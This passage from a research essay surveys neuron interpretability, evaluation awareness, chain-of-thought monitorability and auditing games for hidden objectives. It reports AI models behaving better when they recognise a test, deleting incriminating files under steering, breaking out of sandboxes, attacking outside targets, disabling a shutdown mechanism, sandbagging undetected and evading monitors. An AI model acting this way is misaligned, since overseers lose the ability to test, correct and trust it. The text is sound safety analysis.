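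Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error, about four percentage points, is too small to explain the increase, and the network hasn't changed. But his test was less demanding than the 2023 one, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if a short description of it predicts its activations badly. To find out how much of the increase comes from better tools, someone would have to write new explanations for the 500 neurons and score them by the 2023 method.

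The Qwen figure also counts *neuron poles* instead of whole neurons. Neurons in many recent language models can produce strongly negative outputs as well as strongly positive ones, and a pole is one of these two signs. A neuron that responds positively to boats and negatively to tax law therefore has two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one main job at both poles.

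A pole has *one main job* if its activations serve one recognisable purpose, apart from small, related offshoots. By this standard, another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tools sometimes reported unrelated jobs for it because they analysed only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". He examined small samples more closely and judged that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, at least when strongly active.

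Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. They may agree about what the "diy" neuron does and disagree only about whether that counts as one meaning. Cammarata doesn't think much depends on the count. He cares more about why several meanings share a neuron, because a neuron with three related meanings is much easier to understand than one with three random ones.

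### Predicting what a neuron will do

On 10 November, Goodfire published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which avoids some of this argument by testing whether descriptions of neurons lead to correct predictions. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which processes each token (a word or part of a word) with only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts.

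They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. If that increase is small enough to accept, a researcher explaining one step of the model's work can ignore about 92% of the neurons in those experts.

Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on the purpose. Under the scaling law that Filan used in his exchange with Shah, loss falls with training compute C as C^−0.05, so a 2.9% rise would correspond to training the model with about 44% less compute (1.029^20 ≈ 1.77). This is only a rough guide, because the law is old and silencing neurons isn't the same as training less. But it supports Greenblatt's warning that small differences in measured performance can separate a capable model from a weaker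 one, and the neglected 92% may contain some of what makes the model good.

To study what each neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method fits Cammarata's view that neurons often control what passes through part of the network, and that asking which objects they recognise can be misleading. The paper is more cautious than the essay's title, since it accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

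Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used each description to judge which passages would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the model misjudges 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

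Two other tests were harder. In the first, a model used only the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by disabling the neuron. Gao had proposed a similar test, but he wanted substitutions that don't degrade the model at all. Errors that are tolerable for one neuron might also add up if researchers replaced thousands at once.

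In the second, the researchers gave a model a description of the neuron, and the model used it to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that researchers aren't just inventing a pattern after seeing the examples, because a description that merely fitted old examples would be unlikely to help a model write one that activates the neuron more strongly. The result shows that the description captures what activates the neuron most, but not that it captures everything the neuron does.

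Tigges and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence through the highest 3% and the lowest 3% of their activations. But Oikarinen and Weng had earlier concluded, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. The results may be compatible if Oikarinen and Weng's highest range was much narrower than the top 3%, or if modern language models differ from the networks they studied. If not, descriptions based on strong activations will miss much of what neurons do, and a safety inspector would need to know which result holds for the model being inspected.

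### Other models and other parts of the network

Researchers outside Goodfire had already found signs that neurons were better units of analysis than their reputation suggested. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could describe a language model's circuits with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and with equal accuracy. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the output of a whole block of neurons, which mixes the separate activations together. If neurons do as well, researchers can avoid the errors that autoencoders introduce.

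Results from older vision models are less favourable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like InceptionV1, has an outdated architecture. That would be consistent with his theory, but testing it would require repeating the comparison on an improved network.

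*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published on 28 November, was the first broad check of Goodfire's sparsity result. It tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured the share of neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Both are far above the roughly 8% that Tigges and colleagues found in their one mixture-of-experts model, so the 8% figure isn't typical of language models in general.

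The number of neurons needed per token also rose about twentyfold across the Gemma 3 family, which inneratom-ai takes as evidence against the claim that large models are clean. The two shares imply that the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest (20 × 37.9 / 21.5), so the number a researcher has to consider grows more slowly than the network. But an explanation that involves twenty times as many neurons may be more than twenty times as hard to follow, because the neurons interact.

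Neurons are also only one part of a language model. Information passes between layers through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that features probably do overlap in the stream, because the need for compression is much greater there. She doesn't expect superposition in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also notes that a Goodfire method for breaking a model's weights into working parts found fewer active parts than there were neurons.

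If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be largely correct about neurons, and researchers would still need ways to untangle what passes between them. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, seems to expect this too. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he said he considered the blocks of neurons fairly tractable already, but expected researchers to need one kind of tool for the residual stream and another for attention. A complete account of a model would have to combine all three.

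### From labels to an explanation

One OpenAI employee called the essay a major moment in scientific history, but other researchers objected that it shows little about how much of a whole model anyone understands. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives several of their reactions. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, responded with a sceptical parable.

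Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a researcher could label nearly every neuron in a model and still not know how the neurons work together to produce a plan. Hilton's figure is presumably an estimate of how well researchers understand these interactions, though it's hard to say how anyone would measure that.

Nanda gave an example of what labels might miss. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, too many to check by hand. Such a plan would have to affect later neurons to do anything, so an inspector could in principle discover it there, but only by understanding nearly all of those neurons. In a network with a million neuron poles, the 2–4% that Cammarata can't yet explain would be 20,000 to 40,000 poles. Nanda has argued that nobody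 knows how small an unexplained part must be before it is safe to ignore.

Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some people have taken his claims too far. But he expects the work to become easier, because each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing, much as filling in one word of a crossword helps with the next. He therefore thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. What people call deception, for example, probably consists of several smaller mechanisms that nobody would know to look for beforehand.

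This is nearly the opposite of Google DeepMind's strategy of starting from a safety task. If Cammarata is right, a project that searches only for deception could be choosing the harder problem. He suggests that studying networks in this way might be most of what people need, but he labels this highly speculative and gives no measurement of how fast understanding accumulates. His best example so far is the improved InceptionV1, an image classifier, which doesn't form plans that it could hide. AI agents could do much of the labelling in larger models, which would weaken Shah's argument from the cost of human labour, but someone would still have to check what they found.

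The choice of text also affects how readable a network seems. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted interpretability because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. Explaining how a neuron responds to ordinary documents is less useful if its behaviour changes on unfamiliar inputs. At a minimum, an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would. testingthewaters suggests testing Goodfire's descriptions on random nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts and sequences with invented rules that the model has to learn from the sequences themselves. Strange inputs known to produce odd behaviour would be another good test.

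A description could pass all the tests Goodfire has reported and still fail these. For instance, a neuron in the bookkeeping system might respond to rounding errors in every ordinary ledger, but also to signs that nobody will audit the accounts. If those signs never appear in the researchers' text, they will describe the neuron as a rounding neuron, and that description will predict the neuron's behaviour very well until the system has an opportunity to steal.

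## Can outputs and written reasoning show whether a model is misaligned?

If a developer could tell from the bookkeeping system's ledgers and written reasoning whether it was likely to steal, nobody would need to know what its rounding neuron does. This works only if the system behaves in tests much as it will in use, or writes down enough of its thinking to show that it is likely to steal. Research since September 2025 has made both conditions harder to assume, although outputs and reasoning have been enough to explain some alarming behaviour.

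### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 *honeypots*, invented situations where a model could misbehave, apparently without being caught. In one, the model is a company's assistant and can delete files that prove its own misconduct during a maintenance window, when the deletion won't be logged. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model took no misaligned action in any of the 100 situations. But more than 80% of the time, it wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and say that a model *verbalises* it when it mentions the test in its reasoning or answer.

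Anthropic couldn't solve the problem by counting only the responses that didn't mention a test, because fewer than 20 were left. A model that misbehaves 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving 20 responses in a row without misbehaving. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's researchers therefore tried to suppress the recognition itself and see whether the behaviour changed.

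The researchers built four directions in activation space from pairs of short prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They recorded the model's activations on the last token of each prompt, a₁ and a₂, and took the difference d = a₁ − a₂. Subtracting cancels most of what the prompts have in common, so d points roughly from "real" towards "fictional". Another pair contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation. They then steered the model away from each direction by replacing its activations h with h − cd at every token. They chose the strength c by trial, so that the effect was large but the text stayed coherent. They did the same with ten sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four of these features had become more active on misalignment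 tests over training.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave in at most 8–9% of the honeypots, though for most directions the rate was 1–5% or zero. Subtracting ten randomly chosen autoencoder features of the same size caused no misaligned actions, so the effect probably didn't come just from disturbing the model. This control is weaker for the four directions built from prompts, which the researchers had scaled differently.

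The effect also depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified model | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the research sabotage tasks without any steering. Sonnet 4.5 did better than this even when it noticed tests less, so awareness of being tested can't explain the whole improvement. Anthropic concluded only that the model's good behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness".

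The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. Honeypots are unusually tempting, and 8% is the highest result from 14 directions whose strengths the researchers had tuned to maximise the effect. Even without that selection, 8 cases in 100 would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. The steering may also have damaged the model's judgement. In one transcript the model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether to, which Anthropic says is unusual when models misbehave on their own. And a direction might encode something about ethics as well as tests, although Anthropic thinks this unlikely because its prompts didn't mention good or bad conduct.

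Sonnet 4.5 wasn't necessarily scheming. Anthropic points out that noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing its awareness of being tested mostly made it more willing to go along with harmful instructions, and it didn't start pursuing harmful aims of its own. But under either explanation, the tests made the model look safer than it was, so a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety.

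Anthropic also looked for the effect without steering. It collected 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the features that had grown during training were slightly better than chance at predicting which responses were misaligned. So awareness of being tested probably affects the model's ordinary behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it, but the features explained only a small part of the variation.

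Outsiders could suspect the problem from behaviour alone. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said it couldn't rule out that awareness was partly responsible for Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic itself used a second method that needs only the scores a model gives to each possible next token. It compared Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier model and exaggerated the difference:

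amplified scores = new scores + α(new scores − old scores).

With α = 1, the amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier than Sonnet 4.5 did, including in a case where Sonnet 4.5 hadn't mentioned one. A developer could therefore find signs of unspoken awareness of being tested without reading any activations. The white-box experiment added an estimate of how much that awareness mattered, without requiring a mechanistic explanation. Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism.

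### More awareness, and what it does to a test score

Test awareness was growing in other companies' models too. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during a single training run. They were studying whether deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts, could reduce scheming.

An increase like this makes it hard to compare a model with its own earlier versions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none that it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 7.9%, although its aims haven't changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in later tests by Apollo, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. In the example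 above, recognising that share of tests would lower the measured rate to 4.9%. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment.

Anthropic's newer models raise the same difficulty. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this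 makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the rate fell from 39% only because Mythos 5.2 recognised tests, it must have recognised at least 92% of the scenarios and never escaped in those. That seems unlikely, so much of the improvement is probably real.

A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. But this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. This is the best recent evidence that behavioural tests still work reasonably well, though the effects could be larger in later models.

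Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything outside the exercise was simulated, but Astra sometimes attacked what appeared to be other people's software projects. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the open internet. The institute was not entirely reassured, because other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

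### Why reasoning on the page is informative

A model's written reasoning may include a guess that it is being tested, which is how Apollo and OpenAI could count such cases. The structure of language models gives us reason to expect written reasoning to be revealing. A language model usually computes each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing a token. If a task needs more steps, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back, using the text as working memory.

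Suppose the bookkeeping system is trying to move money through six accounts while keeping every ledger consistent. It has to work out each balance from the one before, and if that takes more steps than its layers allow, it has to write down some of the plan. Segerie's argument for monitoring written reasoning relies on this, but it covers only the reasoning that the system must write down to complete the task. The system doesn't have to write down its goal in moving the money, and it may be able to approve a single false invoice without writing down any reasoning.

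Several developments could make written reasoning less useful for detecting misalignment. Models may learn to do more steps before they write anything, so fewer tasks would require written reasoning. They may also gain control over what they write, so that the text no longer reflects their computation. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, models may learn to leave out what developers would punish. Changes to the architecture can also hide more of the reasoning. With *recurrent depth*, for example, a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so it can do more computation without writing it down. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* discusses OpenAI's use of this technique but warns that some people have drawn overly strong conclusions from it.

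### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI defines *monitorability* as the extent to which a monitoring system can be expected to detect a model's misaligned or otherwise undesirable behaviour. To measure it, OpenAI had Astra carry out tasks and asked a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, what Astra had done. In some tasks, the researchers planted a hint and asked this monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In others, they asked which steps Astra had taken, for example on a mathematical problem that needs certain theorems, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. They compared the monitor's answers with known facts about each run.

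OpenAI scored the monitor by g-mean², the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest runs scores 0.72, and one that flags every run scores zero. OpenAI tested monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

At most lengths of reasoning, Astra's chain of thought was less useful to the monitor than Sol's. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes almost empty. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at greater length. But longer reasoning didn't close the gap in two groups of tasks, because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that the researchers' hint had influenced.

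The monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. This was partly a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hints that had influenced them, but in one set of tasks the monitor did better only because Astra concealed a violation less skilfully. The monitor that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, though still much better than the one that saw only actions. Its decline matters most for Astra's safety, because OpenAI's own monitoring system also sees everything.

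OpenAI also asked the models to follow instructions about how they reasoned, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The odds of compliance rose about elevenfold and then about eightfold, so Astra seems to have continued an existing trend. Developers can no longer assume that a model with this ability is unable to mislead people, though it isn't necessarily inclined to do so.

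When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in writing, Astra could still do far more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI cites, suggest that the length of task a model can do this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers this setting, but the ability would help a model do harmful things without mentioning them in its written reasoning. The ability grew together with Astra's control over its reasoning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and quite confident that changes in architecture didn't cause the increase in control. If both are right, ordinary training for ability may be enough to make written reasoning less informative, even when developers put no direct pressure on it.

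When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the company's own system didn't mark as urgent. A monitor designed for one sabotage test caught almost all the sabotage when it could see everything, but OpenAI had tuned it to catch as much as possible with little regard for false alarms. The researchers found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary text, so the danger may largely be limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade detection, but Astra sometimes tried to do so simply because it knew about the monitor, which Sol had not done.

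OpenAI still released Astra because its other tests suggested that the model respected safety restrictions better than Sol did. But it expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour if later models become harder to monitor at the same rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the findings reinforce the need for ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

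### The same trend at Anthropic

Anthropic, which has its own training methods, has reported similar changes. Lindsey said his team changed priorities partly because Mythos 5.2 had become better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described Mythos 5.1 as one of the best models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

This affects Anthropic's public safety argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, begins its case about misalignment with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harmful things without detection. The report lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.2,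 but not enough to overturn its argument. He agrees for now, but worries that judging each model by its difference from the last could leave an argument in place after many small changes have made it untenable. The changes also matter outside Anthropic because the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

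### When reading and asking were enough

In 2025, while working through a series of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the mechanism that was about to shut it down. Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was trying to finish its tasks and was confused about which instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the model stopped disabling the mechanism. Someone who saw only the model's original actions might have concluded that it wanted to survive.

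Here the black-box methods helped explain the problem as well as detect it. The written reasoning suggested a cause, and the new prompt was a test of that cause. A cunning model would have had little reason to resist so openly in the first place, although it might also have stopped once the instruction was clear and defiance would be obvious. The case is good evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro and weaker evidence about a model that writes down less of its reasoning. Confusion can also do harm, because a confused system may disable its off switch by mistake.

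The UK AI Security Institute ran similar tests on Astra. When Astra's instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. The attacks don't seem to be just another misunderstanding, because in the runs most likely to lead to them, Astra's reasoning always considered what it had permission to do, and it often went ahead anyway. Changing the instructions and reading the model's reasoning therefore gave more cause for concern about Astra than about Gemini.

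Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Sol and Astra each continue them from the same point. An automated monitor flagged 73 seriously misaligned actions by Sol and 34 by Astra, or 53% fewer. A model asked to pick the original continuation over Astra's simulated one was wrong 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. But when OpenAI left out every task in which it found such signs for either model, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

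That is a strong result for behavioural testing, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI could exclude awareness only where the models wrote it down, and Astra writes less down than Sol. The monitor may also miss more of what Astra does than of what Sol does. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor's catch rate for Astra were less than half its rate for Sol (34/73 ≈ 0.47). OpenAI's other results make some decline likely, but they don't suggest one that large.

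### What this means for the claim

Developers can still learn a great deal about current models, including why they misbehave, from what those models do and write. The Gemini case and the Codex simulation are examples, and they count against the view that alignment is impossible without interpretability. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, however, a perfect score partly reflected the model's recognition of the test, and steering gave the most direct estimate of how much. This is evidence that interpretability is more than a helpful extra, although the measured effects of models recognising tests have been modest so far. The decline in monitorability is a better reason to think that alignment will become much harder without white-box methods. If models write less, developers lose evidence they would use to explain suspicious behaviour, as well as the simplest way of noticing that a model has recognised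 a test.

The most useful measurement would be how differently a model behaves in tests it recognises and in otherwise similar situations it takes to be real. Researchers would need to tell whether the model recognises a test without relying on what it writes, perhaps by using natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. If the difference stayed as small as Anthropic reports for Sonnet 5 while models became more capable, behavioural tests would remain informative and the case for needing interpretability would be weaker. If the difference grew, even a very long record of good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in deployment.

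For written reasoning, the corresponding measurement is how often a monitor that sees everything misses subtle sabotage that a model can carry out without writing down any reasoning. Deliberate underperformance in safety research would be a better test than highly destructive actions, because it can look exactly like an honest failure, while OpenAI expects a monitor to catch many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. If the monitor caught nearly all of this underperformance, developers could tolerate much shorter written reasoning. If it missed most of it, they would need other evidence, and the case for looking inside the model would be much stronger.

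## Do methods that look inside find what other methods miss?

If models write down less of their reasoning and recognise more often when they are being tested, developers will want white-box tools to supply the missing evidence. Researchers can check whether these tools do so by comparing them with simpler methods, under the same conditions, on tasks with known answers. Sparse autoencoders, for several years the field's main hope, have mostly done badly in these comparisons. Newer tools that describe activations in words have done better, mainly at suggesting explanations that researchers must then confirm.

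### Why readable features didn't make better probes

A probe trained on raw activations can learn coincidental patterns in its training examples. For example, if most of the harmful requests researchers have collected happen to be long, a probe trained to detect harmful requests may rely partly on length and later miss a short one. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way to avoid this problem. If one of their features represented harmful intent, researchers could train a probe on that feature and a few others, which would give the probe little information about length. The probe should then work better on unfamiliar requests.

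Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this idea in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests that used jailbreaks, then tested them on new jailbreaks. Probes on raw activations were nearly perfect, and probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse.

The reason is probably that an autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features contain no information that the activations lack. They can help a probe only by directing it to the right concept, which requires a feature that is active whenever the concept is present. The team found that features that look interpretable are often inactive on examples where they should be active. If a feature for harmful intent is inactive on 20% of harmful requests, a probe that uses only that feature can catch at most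 80% of them. A probe on the raw activations can still use any sign of harmful intent in the activations for the other 20%.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder probes in conditions that should have suited them, where training examples were few, one class was much rarer than the other, some examples were mislabelled, or the test data differed from the training data. The autoencoder probes won on some individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods didn't consistently improve results. This is more damaging than a low average score, because Nanda's argument for imperfect tools is that even a weak one is worth adding if it catches what the others miss.

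Autoencoders also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, until Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods. They wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that encouraging results had repeatedly misled them, and that the autoencoders' advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Another team had used autoencoder features to remove gender bias from a classifier that guesses people's professions, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

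These results are evidence that autoencoders are worse than probes at detecting a known property. But probes also read activations, so the results don't show that developers can do without white-box methods. They also leave open whether autoencoders help when investigators don't know what they are looking for, which is where Google DeepMind's team had found them most useful.

### Whether searching the training data did the work

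In an auditing game, investigators try to find out what is wrong with a model without being told. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which claimed that reward models (the networks that score a model's answers during training) share 52 odd preferences, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, the investigators had to find the common cause, which was that the model gave whatever answers it predicted a reward model would score highly.

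Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. White-box methods may not explain the difference, because an ordinary search of the training data by meaning proved to be a good way to find the answer.

Bricken and colleagues later gave the investigation to AI agents, which made it easier to change one tool at a time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that these agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mostly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text. That would still be useful to a developer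 who had such text, but a real flaw might come from a few examples among billions, or from no particular examples at all.

### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could find the cause without the training data. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) uses two modified copies of the model under investigation. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

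FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E is the mean over many activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Both copies learn from the same error. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training rewards the ones that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation most closely. The reconstructor learns to turn those descriptions into more accurate activations. Nobody has to label what an activation means. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

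Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) then repeated the auditing game with AI agents and an NLA trained only on general text. It reports that agents with the NLA found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts without access to the model's training data. Agents without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, and found the behaviour described there as a known reward-model bias.

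This is the clearest case so far of a white-box tool finding something that the alternatives miss, although most attempts still failed. An agent that wins 13% of the time has about a 75% chance of winning at least once in ten independent attempts, compared with 26% for one that wins 3% of the time. But someone would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

The advantage was also narrower than it looks from the headline figures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs did little to help agents discover more of the model's odd behaviours, which agents could find by talking to the model. The NLA mostly helped them connect those behaviours to a cause. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, and an auditor who didn't already know the answer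 wouldn't know which layer to choose. Descriptions from an NLA trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs trained two thirds of the way through covered particular biases but not their common cause.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Training rewards the verbaliser for text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true or readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. In some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now train both networks on ordinary summaries first and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. To check for a remaining code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the descriptions seem to convey most of their information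 through their meaning.

A meaningful description can still be false. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such a mistake can even improve the reconstruction, because the chronicle's name gives the reconstructor information about the passage's general topic. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. False claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training while the reconstructions improved.

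The score also barely changes when a description omits a small part of an activation. If the sign that a model is deceiving someone accounts for 1% of the variance, omitting it lowers the score by only 0.01. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may also add things that an activation doesn't contain. For example, a thoughtful reader of a story about blackmail would suspect a trick, so the verbaliser might write that the model suspects one, even if the activation doesn't show this. Investigators can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

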